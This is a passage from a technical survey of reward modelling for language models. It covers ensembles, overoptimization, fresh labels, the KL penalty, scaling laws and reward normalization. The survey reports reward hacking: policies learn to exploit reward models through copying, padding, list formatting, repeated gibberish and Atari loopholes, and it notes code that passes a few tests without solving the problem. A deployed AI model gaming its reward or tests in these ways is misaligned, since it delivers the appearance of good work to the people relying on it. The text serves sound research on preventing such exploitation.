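In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70% as the largest gain). The mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the worst-case and variance-penalized rules did not. With PPO, those two rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

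Disagreement among the ensemble members during PPO helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean evidently moved toward responses that only some members rated highly.

These results are strong, but the conditions favoured ensembles. Randomly flipped labels can lead members that see the data in different orders to make different mistakes, which are the easiest kind to average out. Real labellers also share biases, such as a preference for long summaries, which every member can learn.

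In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles whose members each came from a different one.

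On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. They differed much more in which response they ranked highest in a large set. Two reward models built on different pretrained versions ranked different responses highest out of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. The responses that one reward model ranked highest also scored better with models built on the same pretrained version than with models built on another, so models that shared a pretrained version tended to overrate the same responses.

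The next table gives best-of-n results for Reddit summaries with the 3-billion-parameter reward models. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the untuned policy. Each ensemble averages the scores of five reward models.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble from one pretrained model | 87.3% |
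| Ensemble from five pretrained models | 90% |

How the scores were combined made little difference. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task, where individual errors were probably larger. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues, who mostly used much smaller reward models and noisy labels, saw more benefit from cautious rules.

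The cautious rules also work only if the members' scores share a zero point for each prompt, which comparisons don't determine. If the members' zero points differ, the lowest score is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty to the loss, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against ensembles built on five pretrained models and still found clear failures. In the dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with little information contains few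 errors.

Ensemble members pretrained with different seeds differ in what they have learned about language, but they all learn from the same human comparisons. These comparisons slightly favored longer summaries, for example, and each network extended that preference to lengths it had never seen. Because all the members rewarded length and similar habits, neither the average nor the variance of their scores revealed the problem.

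Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose every model in an ensemble adds one point for a confident tone. The scores would be the same if a confident tone really made responses one point better, so no calculation on the scores alone can detect the error. A designer needs outside evidence, such as human judgments or a program that checks answers.

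Shared errors also limit the value of adding members. If the errors of the J members have the same variance and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the ensemble reduces error variance as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members would. With a correlation of 0.5, four members reduce it as much as 1.6 independent ones would, and an ensemble of any size reduces it no more than two independent members would.

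Afrin and Shihab tested existing reward models from three model families and found that four were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another reward model, so any mistakes in that model look like errors shared by all four, and the true figure may be higher. They also compared six ways of using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 of 120 problems and the other methods for between 9 and 13, so none was clearly better than the mean. Only 3% of the answers were correct, which left little room for differences between the methods to show.

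### Cheaper ensembles

Pretraining a large language model five times to get a more varied ensemble is rarely practical, so researchers have mostly looked for ways to make ensembles use fewer computing resources.

The lightest kind of ensemble uses one shared network with several final layers. On the GPT-2 reward model described earlier, each extra layer would add only 1,280 weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three such layers and found that it reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model. The paper's stated reason for using three is that earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth member, but Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gap between three and four members and little change from four to five.

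Adapters allow more variation. In LoRA, an adapter method, each ensemble member keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights that modify layers throughout the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted exploitation better than ensembles that varied only the final layer.

Weight averaging, which Ramé and colleagues proposed for reward models in 2024, merges the ensemble's members into one network. A weight that is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in three networks becomes 0.3 in the merged network. Scoring a response then takes one pass instead of three, but Hahami and colleagues note that the merged model provides no measure of disagreement between the members. Averaging also makes sense only if the weights play corresponding roles in each network, which in practice usually requires the networks to start from the same pretrained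 model.

All three methods therefore save money by keeping the shared starting point that Gleave and Irving, as well as Eisenstein and colleagues, identified as the main obstacle to variety.

### Choosing comparisons in 2026

Researchers have also returned to the ensemble's other use, choosing what to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that earlier methods for selecting comparisons mainly offer worst-case guarantees. It proposes a selection rule whose guaranteed number of labels depends on how hard the particular problem is.

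*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest experimental result. For each prompt, 30 language models write responses, and an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model estimates how good each response is and how uncertain that estimate is. A selection rule picks two responses, a large language model judges them, and the ensemble trains on the result before the next batch. The best selection rules matched or beat standard ways of building preference datasets with as little as one sixth of the labelled data.

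These rules favour pairs of responses with a large likely gap in quality. One takes two random draws from the range of plausible scores and pairs the best response in one draw with the worst in the other. Another picks the pair in which one response has the highest chance of beating the other under optimistic assumptions. Both outperformed a rule that, much like the 2017 system, sought the greatest uncertainty. If all three networks of 2017 had given one clip a 95% chance of winning, the variance would have been zero and the system would have passed over the pair. The new rules may well choose such a pair, on the theory that a language model learns more from a clear contrast than from a close call.

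*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting prompts and response pairs when models with up to 7 billion parameters were trained by DPO on their own fresh responses. The selection method used no ensemble. It chose prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then pairs with a large difference in the reward implied by the policy itself. Win rates were about the same as with random pairs, but each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. Selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, avoid occasional runs in which its general abilities collapsed.

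The source of the responses may explain much of the difference. A pool of responses from 30 models of very different ability contains many uninformative pairs, so a good selection rule can help more there than among responses from a single policy. Both studies also used AI judges, whose labels are cheap, so selection could save more money where people do the labelling. However, Gleave and Irving used human labels and found no gain.

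## Keeping the reward model valid while the policy changes

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what its judges compared, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy's behaviour. The policy can therefore learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, such as the overlong summaries described earlier.

Ensembles remove some of these errors, but not those that all the members share. Designers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, or penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. The control systems relied on new comparisons, while the language systems combine a penalty with occasional rounds of new labels.

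### Early labels and frozen reward models

Christiano and colleagues tested whether fresh labels were necessary by training reward models only on comparisons from the beginning of training, with labels supplied by a program as in their other ablations. The resulting policies performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers explain that the policy's behaviour shifts during training, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An agent that plays at random loses many more points than it wins, so the early clips probably gave the reward model more information about losing than about scoring. In the full system, judges would soon see an endless volley next to a clip in which the agent scores, and prefer the second.

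For each of their nine games, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run with the full set of labels and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had learned alongside their reward models, although starting with a well-trained reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. They found loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose dramatically while their game scores plummeted.

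These reward models had been trained on labels from an entire successful run, so a lack of late labels cannot explain the failure. The labels had probably corrected the mistakes that one agent exploited, and a new agent, learning along a different path, found others. Agents that trained with fresh labels also sometimes exploited the reward model, especially when the labels were noisy, but the drop in performance was temporary. Once the bad behaviour became common, it appeared in the clips and the annotator could mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

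### Online labels for text

Ziegler and colleagues built a similar online system for GPT-2, in which labellers judged the current policy's text throughout training. Before the policy's nth episode, the system required this many labels:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, N is the final total, and 2,000,000 is the number of episodes. Halfway through training, the system had collected 75% of the N − N₀ additional labels, so the labelling rate fell over time, as it had in 2017. Training paused whenever the labellers fell behind. The system trained the reward model once at the start and 19 more times during the run. In the offline version, all the labels came from the original language model's text.

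Online collection made little difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline models split the labellers' votes evenly on cheerfulness, and the online model won 52% of the comparisons on description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this may be because the tasks needed so little data.

For summaries, they compared the two methods at 60,000 labels and concluded that online collection was better. In their introduction, they say labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time on Reddit posts, but their results table gives 64%, and 65% on news articles. The offline model also often wrote inaccurate summaries.

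This evidence is weaker than the Atari evidence because training runs varied widely. On Reddit posts, a model trained with 30,000 online labels beat the one trained with 60,000 in 60% of comparisons. Extra labels should not make a model worse, so chance differences between runs can apparently produce gaps almost as large as the one between online and offline collection. On ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, the online model led by about three points on news articles and by 0.1 on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the larger gap may be mostly noise.

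### Why the summariser copied

Fresh labels could not correct the copying described earlier. The online policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Policies that had first learned from human-written summaries copied much less but made more factual errors, based on a check of 30 summaries from each model and dataset.

| Model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
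|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | not stated | not stated | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised training only | not stated | not stated | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccurate statements, but the instructions did not mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true, so copying was the easiest way for the policy to avoid mistakes. The policy copied selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of the source for 28.3% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The untuned model also skipped these openings, so this does not show that the reward model had learned more than to reward copying. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained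 policy's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news articles.

Retraining on fresh labels keeps a reward model close to the labellers' current choices. If those choices differ from what the researchers want, as they did here, each round of labels reinforces the error. Online collection also made the problem harder to notice because the system needed labels quickly. By the time quality checks identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's answers.

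### From a continuous stream to batches

The online system was also hard to debug. It ran labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning together, so a bug in any of them could break the whole process, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches would be a better compromise. In each round, people label samples from the current policy, the researchers train a reward model on all the labels so far, and the policy then trains against that fixed model. The next round uses samples from the new policy. This leaves time to check the labels and lets the researchers test each part separately.

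Stiennon and colleagues adopted this method a year later. They call it "offline", although they collected labels in several rounds. Their appendix lists four generations of reward models, trained on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons. The last round included about 8,300 pairs in which both summaries came from the same policy, one of the two that had moved furthest from the supervised model while training against the third-generation reward model. These pairs let the new reward model learn from the kind of text that strong optimization produces. They otherwise improvised their choice of policies to sample, and they think a simpler, more systematic plan would probably work as well.

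The researchers also checked whether the labellers' standards drifted over time. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the supervised model and human-written ones. Each side's win rate stayed about the same, apart from noise.

Each policy still trained for a million episodes against a frozen reward model, the arrangement that had failed in three Atari games. But the training also included a penalty that kept each policy close to the supervised model.

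### The KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who trained a music generator on rewards based on music theory in 2017 and a dialogue model on implicit human preferences in 2019. The policy receives this modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

The average penalty over the policy's responses is β KL(π‖ρ). A change to the policy therefore increases the penalized reward only if it adds more than β points of reward for each extra nat of divergence.

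The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the text on which the reward model is valid, and it discourages the policy from giving the same response every time. In the style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only how cheerful or descriptive it was.

To show what happens without a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original language model, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to maximize the score from a sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews. In their published samples, the policy continued every passage with the same string of words, which included "easily easily easily!". Its average score corresponded to a 99.97% chance that the text was positive. Adding an entropy bonus produced slightly more varied gibberish, because the bonus rewards randomness in the policy's choices but not coherent English.

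The penalty keeps text natural even when the reward is badly wrong. During the project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but not the effect of the penalty. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

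### What the best policy looks like

As described earlier, the ideal policy under a KL penalty reweights the reference model's responses by e^(r/β):

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This follows from rewriting the average modified reward of any policy π on prompt x as

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

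The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the expression is largest when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses, one response scores a point higher than the other, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds by e^(1/0.5), so the higher-scoring response becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other. Their probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the divergence is 0.88 log(0.88/0.5) + 0.12 log(0.12/0.5), or 0.33 nats.

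If the two rewards are 1 and 0, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Subtracting a penalty of 0.5 × 0.33 leaves 0.72. A policy that always gave the better response would earn a reward of 1, but its penalty would be 0.35, leaving 0.65. The best policy therefore still writes the worse response about one time in eight. The next table shows how the result changes with β.

| β | Odds for the better response | Its probability | KL divergence |
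|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.03 nats |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 nats |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.33 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.99995 | 0.69 nats |

Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

The formula also shows why the penalty suppresses gibberish. Suppose a meaningless string is e^100 times less probable than an ordinary sentence under the reference model. It becomes equally likely under the best policy only if its reward is higher by 100β, which is five points when β is 0.05. The penalty is weaker against padding with plausible sentences, which need a much smaller reward lead because the reference model already gives them a reasonable probability.

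Training only approximates the ideal policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal policy's results for the sentiment classifier by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β). After 2 million episodes, their trained policies earned significantly less reward than the ideal policy at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

### Adjusting β during training

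Runs that used the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 6 nats and the current divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The controller limits it to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. When the divergence is below the target, β falls and the policy can move further. Each step changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 steps. The targets were 6 nats for description and 10 for cheerfulness. For summaries, the researchers kept β constant, at 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news articles.

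A target makes runs comparable, but someone still has to decide how far the policy can safely move.

### A fixed anchor and a limit on each step

TRPO, the algorithm that trained the robots in 2017, also limits a KL divergence, but only between the policies just before and after a single update. Its reference point therefore moves with the policy, whereas the KL penalty always measures the distance from the same starting model.

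Limiting the size of each update makes training steadier but does not keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, because many small steps can add up to a large move. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a penalty, the divergence from the initial language model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At that rate, a policy that moves 0.01 nats from its starting point in the first update could be about 100 nats away after 100 updates.

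The 2017 system's policies started with random behaviour, so keeping them close to their starting point would have prevented learning. Ibarz and colleagues started from an imitation of an expert and kept a term in the loss that favoured the expert's actions. That term applied only to situations in the demonstrations, so it did not directly constrain the agent in other situations.

This difference may explain why frozen reward models worked better for text than for games. Another possible explanation is that the text reward models were much larger and started from pretrained language models.

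### When the reward model starts to mislead

Stiennon and colleagues measured how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained policies with different values of β against their third-generation reward model, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

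Small changes in β had a large effect on the policy's divergence from the reference model. Against this reward model, β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold. The formula for the best policy predicts a similar increase. If the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best policy raises the average reward by s²/β and diverges by s²/(2β²) nats, so halving β quadruples the divergence.

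Combining the two expressions gives a gain of s√(2 KL). Improving by one standard deviation therefore requires a KL of 0.5 nats, improving by two requires 2 nats, and improving by three requires 4.5 nats. This is the gain in the reward model's score, and the true gain may be smaller.

In an extreme case, Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy about 250 nats from the reference model. Its summaries conveyed the rough gist of each post, but they were long, badly spelled and almost identical in structure. Most described somebody acting "stubbornly" despite a reasonable compromise, then ended with a rude demand for change and a plea for help. At that distance, a typical summary is more than 10^108 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The final policies were trained against a later reward model with β at 0.05, and they moved much less: 18 nats for the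 1.3-billion-parameter policy and 14 nats for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

### Fitting the curve

Measuring such curves with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and optimized policies against the proxies. They then used the gold model's scores as the true measure of the policies' responses.

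With d defined as √KL, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first term of each formula, ad, is the square-root gain described above, and the term with b bends the curve down.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold right at d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

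Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). This makes the formula more convincing than one chosen after all the results were in.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so their scores stayed useful for longer. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, while going through the same data four times did not change it. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner.

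Divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without making the responses better or worse.

### What fresh labels and penalties can fix

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent random noise, picking high scores partly means picking high noise. When noise and quality both follow normal distributions with the same variance, quality still rises with the score, but only half as much. They think such errors mainly lower a. They argue that the downturn from b comes mostly from responses unlike the training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

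The distinction matters for fresh labels. Suppose that the researchers divide a run into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, so that the policy moves a distance of d/k per round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Compared with one round, k rounds add b d log k to the true score, so four rounds add 1.39bd and sixteen add only twice as much. This prediction comes from the fitted curve, not an experiment, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. But it suggests that a few batches can provide much of the benefit of continuous labelling. It also implies that new labels do not reduce the noise that lowers a.

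In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would, but did not change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between predicted and true quality. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers do not know why. They caution that the finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

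Even if the penalty only acts like early stopping, it is still useful because it lets a run settle at a chosen distance. But choosing the right distance with either method requires an outside measure of quality, such as human evaluations of policies that have moved different amounts.

The gold model also does not capture the copying problem that Ziegler and colleagues had. In this experiment, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition, whereas real labellers can reward something the researchers do not want. Gao and colleagues name this difference as the main limitation of their work.

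The same pattern appears in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality and found that the formula from reinforcement learning fitted them well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The evidence that quality peaks is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve around the peak.

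In the paper, smaller models and policies with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. This agrees with the formula for the best policy, under which plausible padding adds little KL divergence. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### How much data a larger move requires

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their theory, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. A policy with a KL budget of K can then improve on the reference model by at most

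σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K is the square-root gain again. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response that people compared. The expected quality of the best of many random draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

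The policy can therefore usefully move about log(pM) nats, and collecting ten times as many comparisons allows only 2.3 nats more. Moving less misses possible improvement, while moving further risks overoptimization.

Even if p is 1, its highest possible value, the 65,000 comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues correspond to about 12 nats, less than the divergence of either of their final policies. Those policies did not necessarily go too far, since reinforcement learning uses divergence inefficiently. The theory also leaves out most of what makes a reward model useful, which is that a real network can apply what it learned from one response to similar ones that nobody has compared.

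Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true quality that optimizing against it could reach at any strength. With noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak, compared with 48% to 57% for a straight line in M.

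A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels, so the experiments are strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly but weaker evidence for the exact formula. They used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of responses by e^(r/β), so the results still need testing on policies trained by reinforcement learning. They also need testing on human labels.

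### Training without the penalty

Some developers of reasoning models omit the KL penalty when a program can check the answers. The penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy's responses similar to those on which a learned reward is accurate. A program that compares the final answer with a known solution remains just as accurate when the policy changes a lot and its responses become unusual.

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model can also hold back new ways of reasoning. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one earns none and the penalty coefficient β is 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct response over a wrong one by e^20, or about 500 million. That is more than enough for a short answer. But a solution thousands of tokens long, in a style that the reference model rarely uses, could easily start with a probability below one in 500 million. Dropping the penalty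 also saves memory and computation, because the reference model no longer has to process every response.

The case for dropping the penalty is weaker when the check is incomplete. If a program accepts any code that passes a few tests, a policy can learn to pass them without solving the problem. A reward for correct answers also does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. When the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, the policy can still move beyond that model's training data, so the original reason for the penalty remains.

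## The scale and zero point of the reward

The strength of a KL penalty depends on the scale of the reward. Human comparisons determine that scale only loosely and don't determine its zero point at all, so each of the five systems adjusted its reward model's output before using it.

### An offset that cancels

Adding a constant c to the reward at every time step in the 2017 system raises the total reward of each 25-step clip by 25c. The difference between two clips' totals therefore stays the same, and so does the loss. Because all the clips in a task had the same length, no number of comparisons could have determined c.

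A constant added to the reward at every step can still affect training if episodes vary in length. When an episode ends as soon as a robot falls, adding a point per step encourages the robot to stay upright, while subtracting one encourages falling quickly. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings for another reason, but this also made the constant harmless, because every policy then receives it equally often. Their Atari agents experienced the game as one continuous episode with a discount factor of 0.99, so a constant c would add 100c to every return without changing which policy is best.

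In text generation, people compare only responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can add any amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt x without changing its loss. For example, it could add 10 points to every response to one prompt and subtract 10 from every response to another. A poor answer to the first prompt might then outscore an excellent answer to the second by almost 20 points. The control tasks did not allow this because judges compared clips that began in different states, which put all the states on one scale.

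Adding an offset C(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the reward does not change the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β. The offset multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, e^(C(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. In practice, large offsets give the value function more to learn and can add noise to the policy's updates.

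### How far the loss fixes the scale

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the size of the gaps between reward scores as well as their order. As Ouyang et al. note, a difference in reward represents the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. If labellers choose A over B 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap is one point. Doubling every score would change the prediction to 88% and increase the loss. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. both call the scale of their reward models arbitrary, which is true if only the order of the scores matters.

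The loss fixes the scale only where labels disagree. If everyone prefers A, widening the reward gap always lowers the loss, from 0.05 nats at three points to 0.007 at five. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) identifies this excessive growth as a weakness of Bradley-Terry reward models and adds a loss term that keeps the best gap finite. Most pairs also have only one label, so labels can disagree only across similar pairs, not on the same pair. A network that memorises its labels can make its gaps far too large.

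The scale of the reward depends partly on the length of training, the regularization and the assumed error rate. To fit 90% agreement, the plain loss requires a reward gap of 2.2 points, while the 2017 loss, which allows for random answers, requires 2.8. A program supplied most of the Atari labels in 2018, so apart from ties there was little disagreement to limit the scale.

Reinforcement learning algorithms have settings tuned for rewards of a certain size. An entropy bonus, which rewards random actions, matters less when the other rewards are large, for instance. The value function usually learns by minimising a squared error, and doubling the rewards quadruples that error. Rescaling the reward is easier than retuning these settings for every new reward model.

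### Five systems, five rules

| System | Zero point | Spread | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Mean reward | Standard deviation 1 | Usual preprocessing, and comparisons leave the zero point open |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Mean reward | Standard deviation 0.05 | Allows the same optimizer settings as the game's own reward |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Mean over labelled clips | Standard deviation 0.05 | Stable training |
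| Ziegler and colleagues | Mean over the reference model's responses | Variance 1 | Consistent scale throughout training |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Mean over human-written summaries | No rescaling described | None |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Mean over labellers' example answers | No rescaling described | The loss ignores shifts |

The standard deviation of 0.05 used for Atari, compared with 1 for robots, is consistent with how rare rewards are in these games. The standard setup clips rewards to between −1 and 1, and in a game that gives one point on one step in 400, their standard deviation is about 0.05. Christiano and colleagues say they could equally have changed the learning rate and entropy bonus. They used an entropy bonus of 0.01 on Atari and on nearly all the robot tasks, so relative to the spread of the rewards, it was 20 times stronger on Atari.

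In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues renormalized the reward every 100,000 steps, or about 500 times in a run of 50 million steps. They chose a scale of 0.05 by experiment and describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the reward scale. Their agent was also sensitive because the term in its loss that favoured the expert's actions used a fixed margin, which matters less when rewards are larger. The agent learned partly from stored experience, but it recomputed the rewards with the current reward model, so old experience did not keep an outdated scale.

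Ziegler and colleagues kept retraining their online reward model. Without normalization, each version could have had a different scale, and the same β would have given a penalty of different strength relative to the reward. They normalized with a single mean and variance across all prompts, which preserves the differences in average score between prompts. If these differences account for 64% of a total variance of 1, the scores for a single prompt have a standard deviation of only 0.6. The KL penalty is then stronger, relative to the differences between responses to the same prompt, than the total variance suggests.

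"Learning to summarize from human feedback" and "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" moved only the zero point, so that human-written text scored zero on average. This makes a training curve easier to read, since a positive average suggests that the policy's text now scores higher than the human text. Comparing a single response with zero is less reliable because the human text for that prompt may have scored well above or below zero.

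### Twice the reward or half the penalty

Doubling the reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β, so a change of scale can alter a policy considerably. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, a one-point gap and a β of 0.5, the ideal policy wrote the better response 88% of the time. Doubling the scores raises the odds of the better response to e^4, or about 55 to 1, and its probability to 98%. The divergence from the reference model grows from 0.33 to 0.60 nats.

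A value of β therefore means little without the reward scale. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for Reddit summaries with rewards of variance 1, while Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 with unscaled log odds for their final policies. If those log odds had a standard deviation of 2, a β of 0.05 would be equivalent to 0.025 with rewards of variance 1, a weaker penalty than 0.03. A controller that adjusts β to reach a target divergence avoids this problem because it eventually doubles β if the reward doubles.

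### A fixed score among learned ones

The zero point matters again when a designer mixes learned scores with fixed ones. Ziegler and colleagues wanted text to stop at a natural place, so in the style tasks they gave a reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, regardless of the reward model's score. Summaries without a line break between tokens 55 and 75 also received −1.

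The reference model's responses have scores with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a score of −1 is worse than about 84% of them if the scores follow a normal distribution. If the scores had averaged −5, −1 would have been an excellent score, and the policy would have learned to end its text badly. The penalty grows as the policy improves, since a policy that usually scores 2 loses 3 points by ending badly.

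Even after normalizing over all prompts, the opposite problem can still occur on individual prompts. If responses to one difficult prompt average −2, a badly ended response gains a point over that average. Subtracting a fixed amount from the learned score would avoid this, because the deduction would be the same for every prompt.

### Centering the reward during training

Some designers fix the zero point while training the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their ensembles with the penalty η(r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², where η is a small positive number. This pulls the two scores toward opposite values, such as 3 and −3, which removes most of the prompt offset without directly limiting the gap between them.

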